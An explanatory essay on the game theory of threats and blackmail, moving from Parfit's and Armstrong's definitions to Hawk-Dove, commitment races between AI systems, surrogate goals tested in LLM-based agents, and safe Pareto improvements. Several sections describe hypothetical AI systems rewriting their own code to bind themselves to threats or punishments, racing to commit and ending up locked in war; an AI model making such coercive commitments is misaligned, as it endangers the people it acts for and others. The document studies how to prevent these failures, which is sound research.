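A bank tells a borrower that it will repossess her house unless she pays her mortgage. By Parfit's test this is a warning, because selling the house recovers the bank's money. The purpose test gives the same result, since the bank would want the house back even if nothing could persuade her to pay. The baseline test wrongly classes the statement as a threat if she treats living there without paying as the default. If she also ignores threats, she would refuse to pay and lose her home.

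The case becomes harder if repossession costs more than the house is worth, and the bank does it only to keep other borrowers paying. By Parfit's test, the bank is making a threat if we count only this loan, because it loses by repossessing, but it is giving a warning if we also count the other borrowers, because then it gains. Likewise, if a coercive Baron expects at least 26 later victims to give in because he made an example of this one, he gains by pressing Nuke, so by Parfit's test "I shall press Nuke" becomes a warning.

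The purpose test avoids this if the Countess applies it to everyone the Baron hopes to influence, since he would have no reason to press if no victim would ever respond. But the bank would not repossess at a loss either if no borrower would ever respond, so the purpose test alone cannot separate the two cases. They differ in the default, which is what happens when the Baron or the bank expects to be ignored. The bank would not lend, so the borrower would have no house, while the Baron's victims would still get at least the 1 they get from mutual defection. Being someone who responds therefore helps the borrower but hurts the Countess.

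Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a driver. It has no payoffs, so Parfit's test does not apply. Whether or not she swerves, she is worse off than she would be on a clear road, so if a clear road is her default, the boulder counts as a threat under the baseline test. If she refused to give in and did not swerve, it would crush her. Vladimir Nesov used a similar case against Kennaway's starting point. If a landslide was already heading for your house before a negotiation began, things will get worse for reasons unrelated to the negotiation. He asked what distinguishes the landslide from an opponent whose decisions also follow a fixed procedure.

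Under the purpose test, the driver should swerve, because the boulder would roll down the hill even if drivers never swerved. If someone pushed it because he expected drivers to get out of the way, she has to apply the test to him. Even then, refusing to swerve won't stop a boulder that is already moving. Refusing can help her only if he knows before pushing the boulder that she will refuse.

A messenger can hide a threat in the same way. Suppose a company orders its complaints staff to refuse every refund and never to refer a call to a manager. A clerk who gave way would lose his job, so by Parfit's test his refusal is a warning. He would also refuse whether or not refusing influenced the customer. But the company gave him those orders because it expects customers to give up. The customer should therefore apply the tests to the company's decision to issue the orders, since the clerk only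 carries them out.

The power to inflict the penalty can even pass to someone who would gain by using it. Suppose a woman has evidence that would ruin both her and a president if published, so she cannot credibly threaten to publish it. She sells it to the president's election rival, who tells the president to withdraw from the race. The rival would gain by publishing, so his demand is a warning by Parfit's test, and it also passes the purpose test. The woman, however, sells the evidence only because she expects the president to withdraw and the evidence to stay secret.

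The Baron could similarly train himself to enjoy pressing Nuke, so that he would no longer suffer by carrying out the threat. If the Countess looked only at what he wants now, she would conclude that he was giving a warning. To recognize the threat, she has to ask whether he would have changed himself if he had expected her to refuse. This may be hard to answer even if she can read his code, because the line that presses Nuke could be the same whether his designer wrote it to extort people or for some other reason.

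### Armstrong's failed definitions

Armstrong combined all three ideas in one definition, in which I commit to doing X unless you do Y. Doing X is against my interests, and I would not do it if I knew you would never do Y. You would prefer that I had not made the commitment. If X is publishing letters that embarrass us both and Y is paying me, this is a standard case of blackmail.

But suppose I own something you want, worth £9 to me, and commit myself to reject any offer of £10 or less. Rejecting £9.50 would be against my interests, I would not do it if I knew you would never pay more, and you would prefer that I had not committed myself. All the conditions hold, yet I am only haggling over a price. Armstrong added that if I had paid £500 for the object and you valued it at £1,000, my stubbornness would seem entirely reasonable, though the formal structure would be the same.

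In a longer version, Armstrong told a story in which the Countess owns one of the god Hermes's winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the other. The Baron remembers seeing the other in a shop and hurries to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it himself, and she would rather buy it from the shop herself. His behaviour fits the definition, although many people would call it sharp trading.

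Armstrong then varied the story to see which details mattered. The Baron already owns the sandal and has ordered his staff to give it to charity, but he cancels the donation so that he can sell it. Later he pays the god Hephaestus to make a new one, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to make one for her. Having spent 19.98 silver pieces, he swears to accept no less than 20 and orders an assistant to kill his prized kangaroo if he fails to get that price. Finally, he considers giving her the sandal but decides against it. Each choice makes sense only because he hopes that she will pay, and each leaves her worse off than if he had chosen differently. The definition therefore covers all of them, including his decision not to give her the sandal.

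Philosophers have disagreed about cases like the one with Hephaestus. According to Kiener, David Zimmerman argued in 1981 that an offer can coerce if the person making it is keeping the other from something better. His example is someone who offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking for another. Joel Feinberg required only that the offer leave no acceptable alternative, even if the person making it did not cause the bad situation.

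A definition that does not capture the meaning of "blackmail" may still help the Countess decide well. If the Baron knows that she will never pay an inflated price for the sandal, he has no reason to rush to the shop, and she can buy it herself. She therefore benefits from treating his purchase as a threat, even if others would not call it one. An importer who brings her a sandal she could not otherwise have found also acts only because he expects her to buy it, but if he knew she would refuse, he would not bring it and she would have no sandal.

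Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, used this kind of regret to propose a definition in which your commitment is blackmail if it makes me wish I had visibly committed beforehand not to do what you want. Armstrong replied that this covered every example he had come up with, including the haggling. Any buyer would like the seller to know that she will never pay more than a low price.

The Baron's randomised plan shows why haggling is so hard to exclude. Compared with mutual defection, the plan is an offer. But suppose the Countess answers that she will cooperate only if he plays copycat. If he agrees, they both get 3, and if he insists on his own plan, they both get 1. Insisting now hurts him as well as her, and he would stop if it could not influence her. His refusal to improve the plan is therefore a threat by both Parfit's test and the purpose test. Her refusal to accept less than copycat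 is a threat for the same reason, since she too would be giving up a small gain to get a larger one.

### Nesov's doubt

Nesov suggested that when people call something "blackmail", they may only be expressing a feeling that they should not cooperate, reached through reasoning they cannot inspect. The word may not describe any property of the decision problem. If so, the advice "don't respond to blackmail" gives almost no guidance, because recognising a case as blackmail means you have already decided to refuse.

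He also questioned what made the default special, since it can no longer happen once someone has threatened you. Without a default, though, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so a stranger who doesn't blow up your car would count as giving you a present. The suspended Nuke habit shows why the default matters. Nuclear blackmail and a real offer to stop pressing can leave the Countess with the same payoffs, 0 for agreeing and −100 for refusing, so she can't tell from the payoffs alone which she faces.

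So Nesov was right about the choice once the Baron has spoken. The difference appears only in a larger problem that includes how the Baron decided what to say. To make the distinction, a program needs more information than the table of payoffs, such as the Baron's code or how he has treated people who refuse.

In a later comment, Cunningham treated both trade and blackmail as ways of dividing a gain. If an object is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to a buyer, a sale creates £991 for them to share. Destroying embarrassing letters instead of publishing them also produces a gain. The natural division is for each person to keep what they would have lost through publication, which is what happens if the blackmailer destroys the letters and asks for nothing. A blackmailer who also demands money is asking for more than his share. A player who insists on a fair share can therefore trade and still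 refuse blackmail.

Another commenter, wedrifid, compared blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, leaving both with nothing if he rejects it. He suggested, only partly in jest, that calling something blackmail is what deciding to reject feels like from the inside. Nesov found this explanation satisfactory because it replaced the vague idea of "not cooperating" with a definite move in a game.

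Under this explanation, each player still needs a *fair point*, the division they consider fair and are willing to settle on. If the Countess measures gains from (−100, −100), nuclear blackmail gives the Baron 105 and her 100, so a standard of rough equality would not rule it out. She rejects it only if she insists on something closer to the 103 each that mutual cooperation would bring. Whether she accepts the randomised plan also depends on her fair point. Compared with mutual defection, he gains 3.32 from the plan and she gains 0.02. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had a general method for finding the fair division, and was unsure whether a finished theory would treat unfair bargains and blackmail as the same problem.

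### What a mistake costs

The Countess gets 1 instead of 3 if she mistakes copycat for a threat. If she mistakes nuclear blackmail for an offer, she gets 0, whereas a selective Baron who expected her to refuse would have let her get 3.

The worst mistake is to treat something like the boulder as a threat. Suppose a machine will set off Nuke unless she cooperates with a defecting Baron, and nobody built it to influence her. To her, it looks exactly like nuclear blackmail. Suppose also that the rest of her encounters are with selective Barons. If she always refuses, the Barons play copycat and the machines go off. If she always gives in, she gets 0 from both. These are the same payoffs as when a selective Baron sometimes misread her, so the limit is the same, and refusing is better only if machines make up less than about 2.9 per cent of her encounters.

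Her own experience will not help her estimate that share, because if she always refuses, selective Barons never threaten her and every apparent threat she meets comes from a machine. She might conclude that refusing is pointless and start to give in, which would give the Barons a reason to imitate the machines.

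## What if the threatener cannot be deterred either?

Ignoring threats protects the Countess only if the Baron gives up threats that no longer benefit him. In *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, the anonymous poster who quoted Yudkowsky imagined a Baron who would not give them up. This Baron has a good reason to press Nuke even against someone who ignores threats, because his other victims will see that ignoring him does not protect them and will keep surrendering. He accepts an occasional disaster in exchange for their surrender.

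This Baron is a rock himself. He defects and presses Nuke against anyone who does not cooperate, even players he cannot influence. The poster asked whether a follower of logical decision theory who met him would refuse, so that both get −100, or do "the sensible thing" and cooperate.

Yudkowsky had already made an exception for opponents who accept a loss in order to punish particular ways of deciding, but this Baron only partly fits it. He loses 101 points whenever he presses Nuke against a rock instead of defecting, but he expects to earn more than that from victims who yield. In a discussion under Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky considered opponents who punish others for learning something, and remarked that one who gained by it would not be "perverse". The exception therefore covers the Baron if none of his other victims surrender, but not if enough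 of them do to make his threats profitable.

### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Hawk-Dove

The poster described the result as a different game, *Hawk-Dove*, also known as Chicken. A Hawk makes a demand by committing to defect, and to press Nuke if the other player doesn't cooperate. A Dove makes no demand, cooperates with other Doves and gives in to Hawks.

| Baron's choice (down), Countess's choice (across) | Demand | Do not demand |
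|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | (−100, −100) | (5, 0) |
| **Do not demand** | (0, 5) | (3, 3) |

Neither choice dominates the other, because giving in is better against a player who demands (0 rather than −100), while demanding is better against a player who does not (5 rather than 3). The game has two equilibria in which one player demands and the other gives in, and each player prefers the one in which they make the demand.

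In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. If the Countess demands with probability *x*, the Baron's average payoffs are:

- from demanding: 5 × (1 − *x*) − 100*x* = 5 − 105*x*
- from not demanding: 3 × (1 − *x*) + 0 × *x* = 3 − 3*x*

These are equal when 102*x* = 2, so *x* is 1/51. The table is symmetric, so the Countess is indifferent when the Baron demands with the same probability. Each player then averages 150/51, or about 2.94, and they both demand in one game out of 2,601.

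The fraction also works as a rule for a single player. The Baron should demand whenever he thinks the chance that the Countess will demand is below 1/51, or just under 2 per cent. This threshold is almost the same as the share of rocks that made nuclear blackmail worse than copycat. The two differ slightly because a copycat gets 1 from a rock that defects, while a Dove gets 0 from a Hawk.

The poster counted anything other than cooperating with the Baron as playing Hawk. This treats a Countess who makes her own demands the same as a threat-ignorer who only refuses the Baron's. Both do equally badly against a Hawk, but the threat-ignorer gets 3 with a Dove, where a Hawk would take 5 and leave the Dove with nothing. The threat-ignorer does as well as a Dove against everyone except Hawks, and 100 points worse against them, so ignoring threats is still worthwhile only if it makes demands less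 common.

A commenter on Soto's post concluded that neither Dove nor Hawk can be the right response to a program that always plays Hawk. If you would play Dove against it, your opponents will turn themselves into that program. If you would play Hawk, you are much the same program yourself, and two such programs produce the worst outcome in the table.

### Why a Baron might refuse to adapt

The Countess does not let her action depend on threats, because a player who responds to threats invites them. The Baron can reason the same way. If he dropped his demand whenever a target was going to refuse, every target would have a reason to refuse, so he does not let his demand depend on refusals.

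In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk responded to people who think that powerful AI systems can avoid conflict by committing to fair demands and resisting unfair ones. He argued that such commitments are enough only if nearly everyone else makes them too, or if the others adapt to whoever does. But a player who commits in this way is refusing to adapt to the others because she fears being exploited. She should not be very confident that they will adapt to her, since they may refuse for the same reason.

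DiGiovanni also doubted that nearly everyone would settle on the same approach. Two players can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, or disagree about what counts as evidence about each other. No single way of bargaining is the most effective, because how well each one works depends on the opponents, and players with different histories will have learned from different opponents.

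The two sides are not perfectly alike, though, because only fair demands are compatible with one another. If both players insist on mutual cooperation, they each get 3, but if both insist on getting 5, they each get −100. DiGiovanni accepted a similar point. He did not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of players will accept fair ones. He claimed only that some players may still think aggressive demands are worth the risk.

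Under the payoffs in the table, two careful players could both gamble and lose. Suppose the Baron and the Countess are each 99 per cent sure that the other will not demand. Each then expects an average of 3.95 from demanding and 2.97 from not demanding, so both demand, and both get −100. If each had been only 97 per cent sure, the averages would have been 1.85 and 2.91, so neither would have demanded and both would have got 3. In DiGiovanni's terms, a strategy can be the best one *ex ante*, given what a player believes beforehand, and turn out disastrous for everybody *ex post*.

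Some theorists hope that *updateless* players would avoid such collisions. An updateless player follows the plan that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation. Similarly, under functional decision theory, the Countess should refuse even after the Baron has threatened her. Soto argued that updatelessness leaves open how much the plan should depend on what the player learns about its opponent. Making her action depend more on the Baron's helps the Countess avoid a collision but also makes her easier to exploit. In Soto's view, no rule determines the right amount of dependence for every set of beliefs, so two updateless players who start with different beliefs may choose plans that collide.

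Yudkowsky objected that an updateless player never has to fear information, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said his description of such players as scared to learn was only a caricature. The difficulty, he said, is that the past self has to decide which facts its later actions may depend on before it knows whom it will meet. DiGiovanni argued that in Chicken, two updateless players who both refuse to take account of each other's demands are back to choosing simultaneously, and the more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to demand.

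Soto thought that intelligence helps less with this problem than with others, so even very intelligent players might not find a way round it. Getting better at Go makes it easier for a player to beat a given human, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter players can think of better ways to coordinate, but also of better ways to get a little more for themselves. Soto allowed that coordination might still improve faster than trickery, but he thought that this further assumption needed its own defence.

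### Commitment races

If a player gains by committing before the other can respond, both have a reason to hurry. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could lead them to commit before thinking properly about what they are committing to.

He was concerned with players he called *consequentialists*, who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to yield, and cowards because they yield to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one who commits first controls the other. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins.

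Committing "first" means committing before learning about the other player's commitments, whichever player acts earlier in time. Each player learns about the other while making its own choices, and a consequentialist yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose the Countess is a consequentialist and works out, just by thinking about the Baron, that he will demand 5 from her. She will now give in, even if he has not yet been built. She would have done better to bind herself before thinking about him, and the Baron has the same reason to bind himself before thinking about her.

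In Kokotajlo's example of a collision, two well-intentioned AI systems each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. They use different standard formulas for a fair division. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. Nash's formula maximises the product of the players' gains, while the other gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained. Both pick (3, 3) in the symmetric game between the Baron and the Countess, but they can disagree when the players' positions are unequal. When the two systems meet years later, each sees the other's idea of a reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into war.

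Being able to read each other's commitments does not always prevent this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (2026) research agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, both may commit before either sees what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if it discovers that their demands are incompatible. But the other could exploit that promise by demanding more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

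Kokotajlo considered the objection that no intelligent system would be so stupid. He replied that these systems have a reason to wait and learn more, but also a reason to commit while they can still influence others. Each benefits from committing early, even though they would collectively benefit from waiting. They may therefore be less wise when they commit than they, or even we, would be later.

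Others had pointed out to him that people seldom ruin each other over threats. One of his answers was that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its own code. He described a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked readers to imagine what would have happened if she could have committed herself to anything she liked.

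Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo in the comments that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when faced with an apparently committed opponent. He argued that a sensible player would accept greedy demands just rarely enough that they earned no more on average than fair ones, and that committing sooner would not change this.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope. Yudkowsky's player was not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because it refuses some offers that it would do better to accept. Kokotajlo was worried about the agents that people will actually build. He thought that experts asked for a theory of rationality would probably offer one of the standard theories, which tell a player to make the best reply to whatever the other has done. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that it had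 a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural issue he did not know how to resolve, and said he had been describing what a solution would have to look like.

### Refusing rocks that somebody made to influence you

One proposed solution extends the purpose test. The Countess gives in to a rock that would have been there anyway, such as a boulder or a faulty machine, but refuses any rock that exists because someone expected her to give in. A Baron who turns himself into a Hawk because he expects her to give in would then gain nothing.

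One commenter in the debate over commitment races pointed out a gap in this proposal. Suppose a Baron binds himself to the Hawk strategy without predicting her at all, perhaps out of haste or stubbornness. Her policy had no influence on his commitment, so under this rule she gives in, and he gets 5. Becoming a Hawk therefore benefits the Baron, as long as he does not know that it will. The rule protects her against careful opponents but not reckless ones.

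Deterrence might fail only briefly. If later designers copy the reckless Baron because he did well, the copies exist because players like the Countess gave in, even though nobody made a prediction about her. She would then have to refuse the copies while still giving in to the original. Their code could be identical, so she could not always tell them apart by reading it. The rule works only if she knows why each Hawk exists and the people making Hawks know that she can tell.

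### Ignoring who committed first

Another proposal is to ignore the order of commitments, since a program's code already fixes its response to every opponent. The Countess can then ask which policy is best for a player in her position, regardless of who committed first.

Without the order, however, nothing in the table distinguishes the players, and so nothing tells either of them to yield. What they need is a reason to choose the same thing and to choose well. Suppose they reason so similarly that whatever probability *x* of demanding one of them settles on, the other settles on too. Each then averages

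3(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*(1 − *x*) − 100*x*² = 3 − *x* − 102*x*².

This is highest when *x* is 0, so neither demands and both get 3.

The link between the players' choices need not be perfect. Suppose the Countess thinks that the Baron will mirror her choice with probability *c*, and will otherwise certainly give in. If she demands, she averages 5 − 105*c*, and if she does not, she gets 3. Demanding is therefore worse if *c* exceeds 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent. Because the penalty is −100, even a slight chance of meeting someone who thinks as she does is a reason not to demand.

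This argument is stronger than DiGiovanni's doubts about convergence might suggest, because it needs only a small chance that the players reason alike. But both must believe that chance exists. A Baron who is sure that the Countess reasons differently and will yield still has a reason to demand. The argument also doesn't help the Countess once the Baron has bound himself, because his choice can no longer mirror hers. It works neatly only because the game is symmetric. If only one player had a button, the players would first have to agree on which of their choices counted as the same.

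A third idea is for players to protect themselves by not looking. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, argued that a player could easily resist influence by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note that reported a potentially fatal flaw and reduced the claim. The proposal might still work, but only by preventing a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. If the Countess doesn't look, the Baron's demand can't influence her, but if he doesn't look either, her demand can't influence him, and they are again playing Chicken simultaneously.

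### Cooperation among targets

The Baron who nukes rocks depends on his other victims. If they all refused, he would have nobody left to impress.

If a Baron is still choosing and knows how many of his targets ignore threats, two in a hundred are enough to deter him, because demanding is no longer worthwhile once just under 2 per cent refuse.

Each target would prefer someone else to do the refusing. If there are no Hawks, threat-ignorers and Doves both get 3. Against a Hawk, a Dove loses 3 points compared with mutual cooperation, and a threat-ignorer loses 103. Refusing protects every target, but when it fails, only those who refused lose the extra 100 points. Targets that could read each other's code might agree to refuse only if enough others were bound to do the same. Otherwise, they would have to trust that the others reason as they do.

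A selective Baron removes this problem because he exploits only the Doves, which gives every Dove a reason to become a threat-ignorer. The nuking-rocks policy is meant to prevent this. A Baron who makes no exceptions takes away the private benefit of being a threat-ignorer, but he gets −100 from each one he meets, where a selective Baron would get 3.

Kokotajlo pointed to a different kind of cooperation. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. In the Hawk-Dove table, a reliable fine of more than 2 points for making a demand would similarly deter demands, since a Hawk would then get less than 3 even from a player who gave in. This involves much smaller losses than waiting for enough targets to risk −100, and it works even if every target is a Dove. But someone has to be able to identify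 the Baron and fine him, and a Baron willing to bring −100 on himself may be hard to fine.

### Giving the Baron something harmless to threaten

These proposals all aim to stop the Baron from making his demand. Other research aims to reduce the damage if he makes it and neither player backs down. The Baron ignored refusals because taking them into account would have meant losing his gains. He may be more willing to accept a change that leaves him no worse off.

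*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains one such change, which it traces to work by Baumann in 2017. Suppose an AI agent acts for Bob, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a *surrogate goal* by making it care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way and the same amount to lose. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob is unharmed.

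The Countess could do something similar. Suppose the Baron has a second, dummy button, which gives him −100 but leaves her with 1. Her designer makes her program respond to the dummy exactly as it responds to Nuke. Suppose also that the program gives in to 99 threats out of 100.

| What the Baron threatens | His average payoff | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nuke | 3.95 | −1 |
| A dummy that takes him to −100 | 3.95 | 0.01 |
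| A dummy that takes him to −90 | 4.05 | 0.01 |

With the first dummy, the Baron does exactly as well as before, and the Countess gains 1.01 points. Since he has no reason to prefer either button, he may still use Nuke. The dummy that loses him fewer points gives him a reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who never notices the surrogate goal then meets more refusals and carries out more real threats.

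The surrogate goal does not end the exploitation. The Countess still averages 0.01, whereas a copycat would have given her 3. Nor does it help against a Baron who bound himself to press Nuke before the dummy existed. It works only if he can choose which button to threaten and believes that her program really treats both buttons alike. But neither player has to judge who deserves what, and the Baron is no worse off, whereas he would lose his gains if she committed never to give in.

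The threatener has reason to doubt that her program will treat the two buttons alike, because only one of them hurts her. Oesterheld and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built surrogate goals into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Instructing the model was the least successful of their four methods. Retraining it on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original, so at that last step it cannot tell that the threat is harmless.

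The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects, such as trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. These results suggest that a designer can get a program to respond to both threats the same way. The experiments tested only the target, so they do not show whether a threatener would trust the program to respond that way.

### Agreeing in advance on a better way to fail

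A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is *safe* if this holds however the players would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over a territory. They could avoid the fighting by instructing their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each party's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. But they have to agree on those chances, and DiGiovanni noted in 2023 that each may suspect the other of bluffing about its strength.

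DiGiovanni and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code. In one of their games, the Baron and the Countess each submit a program to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives the Baron 3 and the Countess 1, slot 2 gives him 1 and her 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Each player expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always chooses the slot its player prefers, and both get 0.

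A *renegotiation program* deals with this by first checking whether the other program can also renegotiate. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. In every other case, the program follows its original plan. Here, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their original choices clash. The players still make the same demands, but a clash now gives them (1, 1) instead of (0, 0).

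The players might fail to agree on an improvement, just as they failed to agree on a slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by finding a minimum payoff that each player should always be willing to accept. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting game the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each player's minimum is 1, which is what slot 3 provides. They prove that, under certain assumptions, players never expect to lose by being willing to renegotiate at least that far. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general.

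In the Hawk-Dove table the efficient outcomes are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 3), so the minimum is 0 each, and a player is no worse off after a collision than after giving in. The Baron and the Countess could reach this minimum with a shared lottery that triggers Nuke one time in 101 and otherwise has both of them defect. If each still demands with probability 1/51, their average payoff rises from 2.94 to 2.98. The gain is small because collisions were already rare. If each had been 99 per cent sure that the other would yield, and both had demanded, renegotiation would have saved them 100 points each.

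The players would do worse if they always defected after a collision. They would then get 1 each from colliding, which is better than giving in. With (1, 1) in place of (−100, −100), the table becomes the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which demanding is the dominant choice. Two players who noticed this would both demand and get 1 each, compared with the 2.94 they averaged while they still feared the button.

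Even the lottery worth 0 weakens the fear that kept demands rare. A player facing a Hawk now gets 0 whether they demand or yield, and still gets 5 instead of 3 by demanding from a Dove. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda compares this to *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Even if a safe Pareto improvement doesn't itself raise demands, players who expect it to make a collision less harmful may choose higher demands from the outset. The agenda therefore predicts that players will take part only when doing so gives the other side no reason to demand more.

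It proposes two ways to make that condition precise and leaves open which one players would insist on. Under *participation independence*, the Baron would make the same demand whether or not the Countess took part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, he would also make the same demand whatever he had believed beforehand about her taking part. The second condition is harder to check because it concerns what he would have done if he had believed something else.

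In 2023, DiGiovanni considered a procedure, suggested by Yudkowsky, in which players who disagree make successive concessions until they reach a deal that is somewhat wasteful but better than fighting. An aggressive player may decline to join if it expects its opponent to back down anyway. If it joined, its opponent would know that the worst conflict had been ruled out and might demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the aggressive player had stayed out. Without that proof, the aggressive player may stay out.

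The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's code exactly. They also assume that the players are certain nobody will punish a program merely for being able to renegotiate, and that players choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way. A Baron who nukes rocks to discourage escape might well punish renegotiation for the same reason. According to the agenda, it is also unclear how well the result holds when one player moves first.

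Surrogate goals may depend even more on timing. If the Countess's program adopts its surrogate goal before it settles its demands, it will care about the threats it expects to face when it sets those demands, so it has no reason to raise them. If it settles its demands while expecting only harmless threats later, it has little reason to hold back. The agenda concludes that surrogate goals arguably work only if players adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment. This gives players another reason to hurry, but two players can both rush to adopt surrogate goals without the conflict that would result if they both rushed to demand 5.

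## Can a player sometimes give in without inviting threats?

A capitulator always gives in to a threat she believes, and a threat-ignorer never does. In the debate over commitment races, Yudkowsky described a player between the two, who sometimes accepts greedy demands, but just rarely enough that someone making them gains no more on average than by making fair ones. Mikhail Samin, a contributor to LessWrong, applied this idea to threats. He took the idea from an online novel by Yudkowsky in which children learn to bargain by dividing twelve sweets.

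### Refusing one bad offer in six

The rule is easiest to follow in the ultimatum game. The Baron proposes how to divide $10 with the Countess, who thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts every offer, he will offer her $1 and keep $9. If she rejects everything below $5, he does best by offering $5. But if he offers $4 anyway, perhaps because he has a different idea of fairness, she rejects it and neither gets anything.

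Under Samin's rule, she accepts $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The Baron keeps $6 when she accepts, so he averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and he would do better by offering her half. She averages about $3.33. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, so he again averages just under $5 and she averages about 56 cents.

The small reduction matters because at exactly 5/6 he would do equally well by offering $4 or $5. In the novel, the reduction grows as offers get worse, so a greedier proposer always does a little worse than a less greedy one.

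Under a simpler rule, the Countess would accept with a probability equal to the share she is offered, so 40 per cent of the time for $4. An even split is still the Baron's best proposal, but she rejects half of those, and each player averages only $2.50. Samin's rule sets the chance of acceptance as high as possible without letting the Baron gain by asking for more than half.

### The bound for a threat

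A refused threat can cost the threatener something, which allows the target to give in more often. Let *f* be the Baron's payoff from the fair deal, *g* his payoff if his threat succeeds, and *L* his loss if he carries it out. If the Countess gives in with probability *p*, he averages

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is less than *f* as long as

*p* < (*f* + *L*)/(*g* + *L*).

In the ultimatum game, a refusal costs the Baron nothing, so *L* is 0 and the bound for an offer of $4 is 5/6, as before. In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, *f* is 3, *g* is 5 and *L* is 100, so the bound is 103/105, or about 98.1 per cent. A Countess who gives in to nuclear blackmail at that rate averages about −1.9, because she gets 0 when she gives in and −100 the other 2 times in 105. A player who ignores threats would get −100 every time.

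A selective Baron who can read her policy has no reason to threaten her, since copycat gets him 3 and the threat slightly less. She therefore gets 3 from him, as she would if she ignored all threats. Her policy does far better than ignoring threats when the Baron mistakes her for a capitulator, because each mistake lowers her score by about 4.9 points instead of 103. The policy is therefore worth the risk if he makes this mistake less than about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for refusing outright.

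It also helps against the indiscriminate Baron, who threatens everyone. The population in the earlier example was 60 per cent copycats, 38 per cent selective Barons and 2 per cent indiscriminate ones. There the capitulator averaged 1.80 and the threat-ignorer 0.94, while a player at the bound averages 2.90.

Samin's rule does not depend on who committed first. If the Baron has sworn to offer $4 whatever happens, the Countess still accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The Baron may refuse to adapt to her policy for the same reason that she refuses to adapt to his threats, in which case he will threaten her anyway. But she then gives in 98 times out of 100, so disaster is rare.

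### What the bound leaves out

The Baron's payoff averages almost 3 even when he insists on his threat. The Countess suffers nearly all the harm from the occasional explosion, so he has only a tiny incentive to stop. If he gains anything else by threatening her, such as a reputation that frightens other people, the bound allows her to give in too often.

Other targets can have the same effect. Suppose half of the Baron's targets are capitulators and half follow Samin's rule, and he cannot tell them apart. He gets 5 from each capitulator and an average of almost 3 from each of the rest, so overall he does better than the 3 he would get from copycat. To deter him, the targets who aren't capitulators have to give in less than 96.2 per cent of the time, and at that limit each of them averages −3.8 when threatened. If nine targets in ten are capitulators, the limit falls to 81 per cent and the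 average to −19.

The formula also assumes that the Baron can get the fair payoff without making a threat. If he can commit to pressing Nuke but cannot make the promise that copycat requires, his alternative to threatening is mutual defection, which gives him 1. The Countess then has to use 1 in place of *f*, which again brings the bound to 96.2 per cent.

The rule leads to large losses when Nuke barely hurts the player who chooses it. In the table, the Countess's payoff from Nuke stays at −100 and only the Baron's changes.

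| Baron's payoff from Nuke | Upper limit on her chance of giving in | Her average when threatened |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 98.1% | −1.9 |
| −10 | 86.7% | −13.3 |
| −1 | 66.7% | −33.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −50 |

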